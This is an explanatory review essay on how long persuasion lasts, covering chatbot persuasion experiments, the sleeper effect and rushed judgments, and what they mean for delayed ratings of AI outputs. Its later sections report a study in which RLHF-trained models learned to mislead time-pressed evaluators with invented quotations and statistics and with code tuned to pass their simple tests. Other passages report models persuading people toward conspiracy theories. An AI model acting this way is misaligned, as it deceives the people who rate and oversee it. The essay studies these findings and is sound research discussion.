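One long-standing explanation is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the substance of a message. People who are motivated and able to do this take the "central route" and weigh the arguments. People who are distracted, uninterested or short of knowledge take the "peripheral route" and rely on surface cues such as the speaker's expertise or likeability. Both routes can change an attitude by the same amount at first, but the model predicts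 that a change made by weighing arguments will last longer, resist counterarguments better and be a better guide to behaviour. One possible reason is that people who have worked through an argument can do so again, while people who agreed because the speaker seemed clever have little reason to keep agreeing once they forget the speaker.

In one experiment from this tradition, students heard about a new exam policy that would begin in either one year or ten. The students it would affect thought more about the proposal. This supports the model's account of when people think hard, but not its claim about how long the resulting attitude change lasts. For that claim, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which attitude change tended to persist less when people had evaluated the message less thoroughly.

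The conspiracy experiments fit the model well. Participants wrote down their own reasons and the chatbot answered them, which gave participants good reason to think about the arguments. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) later ran experiments with 2,193 people, removing one at a time the features of the conversation that might explain the effect. Halving the length of the chatbot's replies made little difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate or telling people in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds. Only instructing the chatbot to persuade without facts and arguments weakened the effect substantially. However, the experiments compared beliefs just before and just after the conversation, so they explain why the effect is large but don't show whether it would have faded faster without facts.

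Political persuasion fits the model less well. In the 2025 experiments, AI models were also most persuasive when instructed to provide information, yet most of the effect disappeared within a month. A defender of the model could reply that a message can contain information without making the reader think about it. The AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would make it a surface cue. But long, rapid messages also give readers less opportunity to argue back, so under the model, AI's effect should fade faster than that of human persuaders, who wrote shorter messages more slowly. The researchers did not observe this, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

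The reply also exposes a weakness in the model, which is that researchers rarely observe elaboration directly. Lyu and colleagues take the persistence of their effects as a sign that people had internalized the chatbots' arguments. If researchers infer deep thought from a lasting effect, and then use deep thought to explain why the effect lasted, no result could count against the model. A proper test would vary how much people think, for instance by distracting half of them during the conversation, and follow both groups for months.

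How long persuasion lasts may depend as much on the subject as on how deeply people thought about it. A conspiracy theory rests on factual claims, and someone who learns that a key piece of evidence was misread may hear nothing afterwards that revives the belief. People keep hearing opposing arguments about taxes or immigration for months, in the news and in conversation. The effect of persuasion then shrinks because of those arguments as well as forgetting, and measuring the share of the effect that remains doesn't separate the two causes.

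### Eight weeks of passing remarks

All these experiments used conversations about one subject, while most people use chatbots for many things and over long periods. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group's single, openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

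The result was weak in large part because only 60% of the people in the covert group ever had a conversation in which basic income came up. If the remarks had no effect on the other 40%, the effect on those who saw them was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Passing remarks apparently do little even when people read them, and the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that their influence built up.

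The comparison is somewhat unequal, though, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as GPT-4o's did in the British study, where about 40% remained after a month, it would shrink to 0.14. The researchers' own side experiment allows a more direct estimate. Early in the project, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them an unusually positive view of social media. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, or 60% of the original. So the method could produce a lasting change when people paid attention to the subject.

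This suggests that a persuasive sentence in a long answer affects approvals less than a conversation about the thing the person will judge. The shopper who asks which television to buy is having that kind of conversation.

### How fading becomes a reversal

The retained share of a persuasive effect is an average on a rating scale, but a person reverses an approval only when their rating falls below a cutoff. Suppose people approve of a plan when they rate it 50 or higher, and a chatbot recommends the plan to someone who would otherwise rate it 45. If the conversation has the average effect from the ten-month study, 12.9 points, the person rates the plan 57.9 and approves. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, the rating is 45 + 5.2 = 50.2, just high enough to approve. If only 1.9 points remain after ten months, the rating is 46.9, and the person has reversed their approval.

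Other starting points give different results.

| Starting view | Just after | With 40% retained | With 1.9 points retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 47.9 | 40.2 | 36.9 |
| 40 | 52.9 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| 45 | 57.9 | 50.2 | 46.9 |
| 49 | 61.9 | 54.2 | 50.9 |
| 55 | 67.9 | 60.2 | 56.9 |

The person who starts at 35 never approves, and those who start at 49 and 55 never reverse. In general, let b be the starting view, s the immediate shift, ρ the retained share and c the line. Fading produces a reversal when

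c − s ≤ b < c − ρs

A person reverses if the conversation moved them over the approval line of 50 but too little of the shift remains to keep them there. The range of starting views that lead to a reversal is (1 − ρ)s points wide, where s is the shift and ρ is the share retained. With a shift of 12.9 points and a retained share of 40%, it runs from 37.1 to 44.8. If starting views were spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 63 people in 100 would approve just after the conversation, and about 8 of those 63 would have reversed a month later. If only 1.9 points of the shift remained, 11 of the 63 would have reversed. These are all excess reversals. There would be more of them if many people started just below the line, and almost none if opinions were polarized.

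The calculation assumes that everyone's opinion fades in the same proportion. An average of 40% retained could also mean that 40% of people keep the whole effect and the other 60% lose all of it. Then 60% of people would reverse within a month whether they started at 45 or 40, instead of none of those who started at 45 and all of those who started at 40. Researchers who want to predict reversals therefore have to report how many people crossed the line and how many crossed back, as well as the average.

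Studies more often report how many people change sides after persuasion than how many later change back. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In the first conspiracy experiment, 27.4% of believers fell below the midpoint of the belief scale after the conversation, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Most of that difference probably lasted, since average belief stayed down for two months.

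### From opinions to ratings of AI outputs

These experiments measured people's opinions of a policy, a moral act or a conspiracy theory, not their opinions of the chatbot's answer. The two can differ, because a reader may admire a well-written case for a policy and still oppose the policy. They are closely connected when the answer is advice, since the shopper would not have stood by the five-star rating after losing the belief behind it.

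The way people form such beliefs probably carries over to rating AI outputs. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that participants who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. People who rate an answer at the end of a conversation have the same difficulty, and nothing in these results suggests that the task of rating makes them better at spotting false claims.

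The speed of fading is much less likely to carry over to approvals of AI outputs. Someone with a long-held view on immigration can drift back to that view, which the calculation above represents as the starting view. A person reading new code, or an itinerary for a city they have never visited, has no earlier opinion of it. Their approval might drift towards their general view of chatbots, or not drift at all.

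Delayed re-rating also differs from these follow-ups because people normally see the chatbot's answer again, whereas participants in the ten-month study re-rated the policies without rereading the conversation. The answer's confident tone and list of reasons may therefore persuade people a second time, in which case a high second rating would be no evidence that the first impression had lasted. Asking people whether they still think the advice was good, before showing them the text again, would come closer to what the persuasion studies measured.

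The models in most of these experiments were also told to persuade, and the control group shows what people would have thought without them. Ordinary answers have no such comparison, because nobody can rate an answer they haven't seen. A researcher could instead write a plain and a persuasive version of the same answer, and have different people rate each version immediately and a month later. The effect of persuasion is the extra approval for the persuasive version, and the retained share is the part of that extra approval that remains after a month.

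People forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so the first ratings could be right even if such an experiment found that most of the extra approval fades. A patient who reads a sound explanation of why they should finish a course of antibiotics may approve of the advice on Monday but doubt it three weeks later, when they remember the side effects and not the explanation. Someone has to check the explanation to decide which judgment was better.

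A lasting effect also doesn't show that the chatbot was right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models moved people substantially in both directions, and participants rated the ones that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative. A later correction reversed the effect, so new information helped these people, and they did not have to wait for the persuasion to fade. In the moral dilemmas experiment, participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot that followed rules or one that weighed consequences. Two weeks later, both groups still leaned towards their chatbot's principles, so the lasting effect doesn't show which principles were right.

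## When delay makes a message more convincing

Persuasion usually fades, but a message that people distrust at first can become more convincing with time. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. The message comes with a discounting cue, which is a reason to doubt it, such as a warning or an untrustworthy source. If the cue loses its influence sooner than the message does, people end up more persuaded than they were at first. In the same way, a rater who marked down an AI answer for a good reason might approve it a month later because the reason no longer came to mind.

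### Discovery and doubt

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and two colleagues studied whether US Army propaganda films changed soldiers' opinions. They measured opinions either five days or nine weeks after a film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger at nine weeks than at five days (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*).

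Hovland and Weiss (1951) set out to test one possible reason, that people discount a message at first because they suspect the communicator's motives. They gave people articles on four subjects, including antihistamines and atomic submarines, and attributed each article to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. The trustworthy sources lost influence over time, while the untrustworthy ones kept theirs or gained a little. Kumkale and Albarracín put the untrustworthy sources' gains at 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the subject, and any one of these gains could be due to chance.

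Even so, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) report in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* that about three quarters of the recent survey texts on their shelves treated the sleeper effect as established. They had failed to produce it in seven experiments with 656 people. In one, a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine argued against the widespread use of penicillin. Participants gave their opinions on a 15-point scale soon after the message and again about two weeks later. Opinions barely moved, although the experiments together had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point.

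Gillig and Greenwald then reread the earlier research and found no laboratory experiment that had reported a statistically significant rise in persuasion from an untrustworthy source. The army researchers had reported one, but only for some of their questions, and they gave no rule for predicting which ones. A 1973 review by Capon and Hulbert had already concluded that researchers would do better to assume the effect did not exist.

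Most of the earlier experiments had found only a relative sleeper effect, in which the gap in persuasiveness between trusted and discredited sources shrinks over time. Suppose people rate a proposal 45 out of 100 if they hear nothing about it, 60 if they hear a trusted expert argue for it, and 47 if they hear a discredited one. If a month later the trusted expert's audience has dropped to 52 and the discredited expert's is still at 47, the gap has shrunk, but nobody has become more convinced. In an absolute sleeper effect, the discredited expert's audience would rise, say from 47 to 54, while people who heard nothing stayed at 45. Only an absolute effect would make a rater approve of something they had rejected.

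The group that hears nothing also helps researchers avoid mistaking recovery from a backfire for delayed persuasion. A message can leave people less favourable than if they had never heard it, and their opinion may then drift back up. Gillig and Greenwald saw this with a message recommending massive doses of vitamin C. Agreement rose over the two weeks but was still below that of people who had not heard the message.

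### Producing the effect reliably

In 1978, Gruder and colleagues argued that few experiments had tested the effect fairly. For a fair test, the message has to be persuasive on its own, and the cue has to cancel that persuasion completely. The cue must then lose its connection with the message while the message is still somewhat persuasive. The team obtained the effect when these conditions held, but not otherwise.

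*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments on which procedures produce these conditions. In the first 16, people read many short messages on a computer and gave their opinions in the same session. Five of the 26 tests for a sleeper effect were statistically significant, and in four of those five the discounting cue came after the message.

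The last experiment repeated one of Gruder's, but on paper instead of on computers and with a much longer delay than the computer experiments. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week, going through each paragraph twice and underlining its main point. In a note after the article, the editor said new research had shown the conclusion to be false. The students rated the trustworthiness of the source and gave their own opinion, which was close to that of students who had read nothing on the subject. Six weeks later, an interviewer telephoned them for what seemed to be an unrelated survey, and their opposition to the four-day week had risen significantly. Students who had seen the editor's note before the article showed no such rise. By then, only 8.4% of the students could correctly recall what the note said.

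### Three explanations

The army researchers attributed this to forgetting. A soldier who distrusts a film because the army made it may later remember the film's argument but not where it came from. But most participants in the 1951 experiment could still name the source at the follow-up.

Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed dissociation, in which the person still remembers both the message and the cue, but the link between them weakens. For example, someone asked for their opinion of atomic submarines thinks of the argument in an article they read but not of the magazine that printed it, even though they could name the magazine if asked.

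Pratkanis and colleagues preferred a third account, differential decay, in which the message and the cue act like two opposing messages. Each has its own effect on opinion, and each effect fades at its own rate. Let M be the initial effect of the message and C that of the cue, and let m and c be the times in which each effect falls by half. As an illustration, the net shift in opinion after time t is then

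shift(t) = M × 2^(−t/m) − C × 2^(−t/c)

Suppose the message and the cue each start with an effect of 20 points, in opposite directions, so the immediate shift is zero. If the message's effect halves every four weeks and the cue's halves every week, the net shift is 6.8 points after one week, peaks at about 9 points between the second and third weeks, and falls to 4.9 after eight. Without the cue, the shift after eight weeks would be 5.0, so by then the cue makes almost no difference. If both effects faded at the same rate, the shift would stay at zero and there would be no sleeper effect.

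In one of the computer experiments, Pratkanis and colleagues saw opinions rise at short delays and then fall back. Differential decay also explains why the warning has to come last, which dissociation by itself does not. Earlier research on opposing messages had found that the first message's effect tends to last longer than the second's. People who see the warning first may also argue with the message as they read it, which weakens the message and ties it to the warning in memory.

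The accounts are hard to separate by testing memory. Someone who can't recall an editor's note may have lost the memory, or may still have it but fail to retrieve it when asked. Kumkale and Albarracín found 11 data sets that recorded how many people remembered the cue, and the sleeper effect was larger where fewer did. All three accounts are consistent with that result.

### What 72 data sets show

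Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports, most of them on American students. Messages with a cue that encouraged acceptance, such as a credible source, lost 0.21 standard deviations of influence between the first and later measurements. Messages with a discounting cue, which gave people a reason to doubt them, gained 0.08. But people who had received no message also moved by 0.08 in the same direction. On average, then, messages with a discounting cue gained influence compared with messages with an acceptance cue (a relative sleeper effect), but not compared with no message, so there was no absolute sleeper effect.

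The gain varied between experiments. It was about 0.25 when the cue came after the message and people had both the ability and the motivation to think about what they read. The review's rough indicators of ability and motivation were whether people read the message more than once, whether the subject mattered to them, and how much they already knew about it.

| | Change when the cue came first (SDs) | Change when the cue came last (SDs) |
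|---|---|---|
| Message read once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Message repeated | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Subject of little consequence to readers | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Subject of real consequence to readers | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Little or moderate prior knowledge | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| High prior knowledge | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Suppose 30 in 100 raters approve of an output just after reading a warning about it. If their scores follow a normal distribution, a rise of 0.25 standard deviations would bring the number to about 39. The rise of 0.08 in the groups without a message would by itself bring it to about 33, so the warning's fading effect would account for about six of the nine extra approvals.

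The figure of 0.25 is based mostly on one message, though. Of the 11 data sets in which people read the message repeatedly and the cue came last, eight used the article on the four-day week or a shortened version of it. Gruder and colleagues tried another message, about a traffic rule, and did not find the effect. Pratkanis and colleagues suspected that the four-day week article was unusually well suited to producing the effect, and they found a weak effect with their own wide range of subjects.

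The type of cue may also matter. Statements that a message was false produced a gain of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for untrustworthy sources. Timing explains part of this difference, because the statements came after the message, while most of the untrustworthy sources were identified before it. When an untrustworthy source was also identified after the message, the gain was 0.09, and the confidence interval included zero.

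Kumkale and Albarracín also found that persuasion later increased most in the experiments where the message had changed opinion least at first. The theory predicts this if a strong cue suppresses a strong message. But they acknowledge that the pattern may be partly a statistical necessity, since regression to the mean would also produce it.

### When the source lasts longer than the argument

The traditional theory assumes that people remember arguments longer than they remember who made them. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) argued in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* that people can instead remember the source longer than the arguments. Many middle-aged Americans remember that Michael Dukakis was governor of Massachusetts, but few remember his arguments about prison reform.

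In their first experiment, 215 students read two advertisements for an invented party in a student election, one about the party's promises and the other about its candidates. Some students saw strong promises, such as higher pay for work-study students, from candidates who seemed unreliable. Others saw credible candidates with weak promises, such as cameras in the registrar's office so that students could check the queue from home. After the students gave their first opinion, the researchers directed their attention to either the promises or the candidates by asking questions about them. The students gave a second opinion about 45 minutes later.

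In three experiments, people's opinions became more favorable over time when they had focused on a credible source that made weak arguments. Opinions also became more favorable when people had focused on strong arguments from an unreliable source, which is the traditional sleeper effect. What people remembered best at the end helped explain which effect occurred. The last experiment used a two-week delay and a different topic.

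The same thing could happen with a poorly argued answer from a well-known AI model. A rater might mark it down for its reasoning, but later remember mainly that a respected model wrote it. Hiding the model's name would remove this risk, though an answer's tone could still make it seem authoritative to a rater.

### Warnings on false news

The warnings that social media companies attach to false stories are a practical test of how long a discounting cue lasts. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) showed Americans 15 political and general news headlines, three of which the researchers had invented. Some participants had to click through a warning before seeing a false headline. Others saw the warning underneath it, and a third group learned that the headline was false only after rating it. At the end of the session, the researchers reminded everyone that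 the flagged stories were made up.

The early warning worked well at first. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people who saw it rated false stories that suited their politics 1.28 points lower than people who had not yet received a warning did. For stories that went against their politics, the difference was 0.73 points. Two weeks later, 418 participants rated the headlines again without warnings. The group that had received the early warning now believed the stories about as much as the group that had received the correction afterwards. On average, participants judged 1.36 of the three invented stories to be true, when guessing would have given 1.5.

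Every participant had received some kind of warning by the second session, so the experiment can't show how much the warnings still helped compared with no warning. Still, it is surprising that belief returned after an early warning, because in the older experiments a cue that came first produced no rise on average. One difference is that Grady and colleagues showed people the headlines again, whereas Pratkanis and colleagues asked for opinions over the telephone.

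Seeing a claim again can make it more believable even if nobody has warned against it. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment on this illusory truth effect, with data from 567 people. Participants first sorted trivia statements by topic, without judging whether they were true. They then rated the truth of some of these statements, mixed with new ones, on the same day and after a day, a week and a month. Repeated statements scored 4.51 on a seven-point scale, and new ones 4.13. The difference appeared at every interval but shrank as the delay grew.

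Grady and colleagues' results may therefore reflect both a fading warning and growing familiarity. Familiarity could also raise a second rating of an AI output, although the trivia experiment used single sentences that few people knew enough to judge. Repetition may raise ratings less for long answers on subjects the rater understands.

More recent experiments used a subtler cue. *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (2025), by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues, reports five experiments in which Chinese participants saw health headlines, some of which began with a word such as "Shocking!". These openings made people believe the headlines less at first. The first experiment began with 503 participants, and when the researchers asked again 54 days later, with the openings removed, belief had risen. The other experiments found the same pattern, including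 after delays of only two weeks. Petrova (2025) describes the experiments in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*.

The researchers used true headlines here to avoid planting false beliefs, so people who became more convinced were moving closer to the facts. The discounting cue had made them too sceptical, and their later judgment was better.

### Forgotten objections in a second rating

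Suppose a rater reads a chatbot's claim that two televisions have 8K resolution and finds it clear and convincing. A fact-checker then adds a note that the manufacturer lists both as 4K, and the rater gives the answer two stars. A month later, the rater sees the answer again without the note. If they have forgotten the correction, they may give it four stars. A developer who treats the later rating as more considered would train the model on the mistake.

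The risk is greatest when the reason for doubt came from outside the output, as it did here. A rater who rereads the output can notice a contradiction between two paragraphs again, but won't see the warning label, failed test or colleague's correction that made them doubt it. They are also unlikely to rediscover a flaw that took half an hour of checking references to find, since few people would repeat the work.

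Careful raters may be no less prone to the sleeper effect. In the older experiments, it was strongest among people who read the message closely, knew the subject and received the discounting cue afterwards. An expert who studies an AI-written report before seeing a fact-check is in much the same position. Studying the report helps them remember its arguments as well as judge them.

These experiments measured opinions of policies, products, candidates and news, and none tested preference labels for AI outputs. They give a reason to look for the effect in those labels, but no estimate of its size there. A direct test could give raters the same flawed answers and show a correction to half of them, chosen at random. Two weeks later, all the raters would rate the answers again, and some of those who had seen the correction would be shown it again. The ratings from people who never saw the correction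 would show how much scores rise from repetition or drift for other reasons.

### Reminding people why they objected

An obvious remedy is to repeat the discounting cue at the second rating. Kelman and Hovland tried this in 1953, reminding some participants of an untrustworthy source just before they gave their later opinion. According to Kumkale and Albarracín's figures, the message's influence fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who were reminded and rose by 0.11 among those who were not. The difference is in the expected direction, but both confidence intervals include zero, and the gap between the groups could also be due to chance.

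Gillig and Greenwald accepted that a reminder can restore the difference between a trusted source and a distrusted one, but pointed out that this doesn't require a sleeper effect, because a reminder could make people distrust a message again even if its influence had never risen in the meantime.

Making the cue more memorable from the start has also had mixed results. In a 1972 experiment by Weber, some participants read a message that named its untrustworthy source 22 times, and others read one that named it twice. After seven weeks, the message had lost 0.76 standard deviations of influence in the first group and almost none in the second. After three weeks, the groups had hardly differed.

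The recent headline experiments count against relying on reminders. In one, Zhou and colleagues showed some participants the original headline again, including the word "Shocking!", before the second rating. Petrova reports that belief rose whether or not people received this reminder. If dissociation were the whole explanation, showing the cue and the claim together again should have restored the doubt. Differential decay fits the result better, because people can remember a cue that no longer has much effect on them.

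However, "Shocking!" is a vague reason for doubt and gives no evidence about whether smoking causes back pain. A note that the manufacturer lists a television as 4K gives the rater a fact to compare with the answer, so repeating it might work better than repeating a general warning. To do this, developers would have to record why a rater objected as well as the score. At the second rating, they could show the reason but hide the earlier score, which the rater might otherwise repeat.

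Reminding raters why they marked an answer down helps only if the reason was sound. A rater may have marked down a correct answer because it was labeled as coming from a small, unfamiliar model. If a month later the rater judges the answer on its content instead, a reminder would bring back the prejudice. Someone has to check whether an old objection was right before showing it again.

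## Judgments made under time pressure

People who approve an AI output in a hurry may never have noticed its faults, so they may have no objection to forget. If haste is the problem, they should reverse many of these approvals as soon as they have more time. Psychologists have run similar experiments with reasoning problems, asking people for a hurried answer and then showing them the same problem again with no time limit.

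### The two-response design

Thompson and colleagues used this two-response design in 2011, and later researchers used it to test a popular theory that people first reach an answer by intuition and then sometimes correct it through slower, effortful thought. If so, most people who end up with the right answer to a tricky problem should have started with the wrong one. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, note that participants in the 2011 experiments spent little time rethinking and hardly ever changed their answers. But they may have done some slower thinking before their "first" answer, since the researchers had only told them to be quick.

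Bago and De Neys therefore made it harder to think before the first answer. They ran four experiments with 419 people in total. In one, they asked for the first answer that came to mind. In another, people had three seconds to click, about as long as a separate group had needed to read the problem and click on something. In a third, people had to remember a pattern of dots while giving their first answer, which left less capacity for reasoning. The last combined the deadline with the dots, and people had to remember the pattern during their second answer too.

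Each person solved two kinds of problem. In the base-rate problems, a group might contain 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and the participant had to say whether a member described as "strong" was more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The description suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour an engineer. The other problems were syllogisms, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the first two statements. The syllogisms are closer to approving an AI output, because the participant judges a finished argument that may sound better than it is.

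Half of the problems were controls, in which the tempting answer was also the correct one.

### How many answers changed

On the tricky problems, people usually gave the same answer twice.

| First answer, then second | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

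On the base-rate problems, people changed 13.3% of their answers. They corrected 15% of their wrong first answers but abandoned 10% of their right ones, so accuracy rose only from 33% to 40%. On the syllogisms, they changed 9.6% of their answers, correcting 11% of the wrong ones and abandoning 8% of the right ones, so accuracy rose only from 46% to 48%.

Most of the correct final answers had also been correct the first time (74.8% on the base-rate problems and 87.6% on the syllogisms). Lucky guesses can't explain this. People guessing between two options would have been right about half the time on every problem, but on the control problems 93% of the hurried base-rate answers and 77% of the hurried syllogism answers were correct. People also don't seem to have been reasoning before they clicked, because correct first answers were no less common when they had to remember the dots.

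On the control problems, people changed 6.4% of their base-rate answers and 9.1% of their syllogism answers, which gives a rough idea of how often people switch for no particular reason. So more time to think may account for about half of the changes on the tricky base-rate problems and almost none on the tricky syllogisms. The baseline is imperfect, since some of the changes on the control problems probably corrected mistakes.

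When people changed their answer to a tricky problem, the new answer was right about three times in four on the base-rate problems and five times in eight on the syllogisms. A developer who saw only these reversals should therefore trust the second answer over the first, but would still often be wrong.

People who later changed their minds had been less confident in their first answer, and they took longer to give their second. Asking raters how confident they are could therefore help a developer decide which outputs to show them again. But this would miss most errors, because people who were wrong both times were typically very confident both times.

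Participants also tended to repeat the same kind of error. About 60% showed the same pattern on all four of the tricky base-rate problems, for example answering wrong both times on each one. This suggests that choosing raters who understand the task may matter more than giving every rater extra time.

Later work has found similar results. *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow* (Voudouri, Bago and colleagues, 2023) used the design with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, such as "red" printed in blue. People had 750 milliseconds to give their first response while remembering a string of digits. Those whose final answer was correct had often been correct the first time. The review *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) describes early experiments in which time pressure or a memory task made people less likely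 to give the answer that supposedly needs deliberation. Larger studies have often found no such effect, or a very small one. In a meta-analysis of cooperation experiments, for example, limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition raised the share of generous choices by an average of only 3.1%.

These problems take seconds, and everything a person needs to solve them is on the screen. Judging an AI output can mean reading a long document or running a program, so a deadline may harm these judgments much more.

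### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

The main evidence on hurried evaluators of AI comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people judged answers a model gave before and after RLHF, to test whether the training made wrong answers harder to spot.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose one of two possible answers to a question and argued for it. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could check the passage. The 35 evaluators were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run the program and write their own tests.

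The evaluators reported how confident they were that the output was correct, and the researchers counted confidence above 50% as approval. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments. The researchers could tell which judgments were correct because several people had answered the QuALITY questions without a time limit and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

For the QuALITY questions, the researchers trained the model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of arguments in the same task, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests, without using a reward model. They chose this rule because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple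 tests.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approve:

false positive rate = wrong outputs approved / all wrong outputs

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model from the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

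Evaluators approved about 41 of every 100 wrong answers before the first kind of training and about 65 afterwards. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues included only problems that the model got wrong both times.

The share of approvals that are mistaken depends on how often the model is right as well as on the false positive rate. Suppose evaluators approve 65% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. If the model gets 90 of 100 questions right, they will approve 81 right answers and 6 or 7 wrong ones, so about 7% of approvals will be mistaken. If the model gets only 50 right, they will approve 45 right answers and 32 or 33 wrong ones, raising the share to about 42%.

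Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after RLHF, although the models became hardly any more accurate. In one of the QuALITY comparisons, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The error rate was this high partly because the researchers counted "I'm not sure" as not approving, which made it an error whenever the model's answer was right.

The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after RLHF, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). But the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to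 rely more on tests. One incorrect program passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

The QuALITY passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Most people need about 15 minutes to read that much, so in three minutes the evaluators could only search the passage for a few relevant lines. The time limit probably caused many of the errors, but Wen and colleagues never varied it, so their results don't show how many.

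They also made sure that nobody judged the same question twice, because a second encounter might have improved their judgment. The study therefore measures errors under a time limit, not how often people later reverse their judgments. If evaluators with more time corrected their mistakes only as often as people did in the two-response experiments, they would withdraw 7 to 10 of the 65 mistaken approvals. At least 55 would remain, far more than the 41 before RLHF. The number remaining could be much lower, because the correct answer to a QuALITY question is in the passage, and people without a time limit had been able to find it.

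### A dispute about the training

The main challenge to the study concerns the training rather than the evaluators. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for QuALITY could see the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether the answer was right. The language model saw only the beginning of each passage, and when Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 89% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model therefore had little to learn from training except how to sound right.

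They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% throughout training in the original study. This improvement depended largely on the full passage, because the newer model stayed close to chance when they shortened the passages again. Even with shortened passages, though, they no longer saw accuracy fall as rewards rose, so the original result also depended on the older model or its prompt.

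In a longer version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that they designed the reward models to be flawed. They argue that real evaluators with little time can't check a long article either, and that many companies still shorten the text given to models in training. Chandna and colleagues respond that the original paper never mentions these choices and presents the training as standard practice. The critics are more convincing on this point, because a hurried person can at least look up a quotation, as the evaluators in the study could, while the reward model had nothing to check it against.

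The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, and they tested only one of the three training setups. They found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions were cut off, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in programming. They also accepted that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

The 24-point increase is therefore a poor estimate of what RLHF does to a typical chatbot. The models were also very small by current standards. But the critique doesn't affect the finding that matters most here, which is how people judged the answers they saw. With three minutes per answer, experienced readers approved about two thirds of the wrong answers from the model after RLHF, which was good at sounding right. They also approved more than 40% of its wrong answers from before RLHF, when it hadn't been trained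 to please people.

### Advice, deadlines and forced pauses

Raters normally see an AI's answer before they have worked out their own. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compares this arrangement, "AI-before", experimentally with "AI-after", in which people answer first and then see the AI's suggestion. Earlier research had found that AI-after slows people down and reduces over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong). The researchers therefore predicted that time pressure would increase over-reliance with AI-before, but not necessarily with AI-after.

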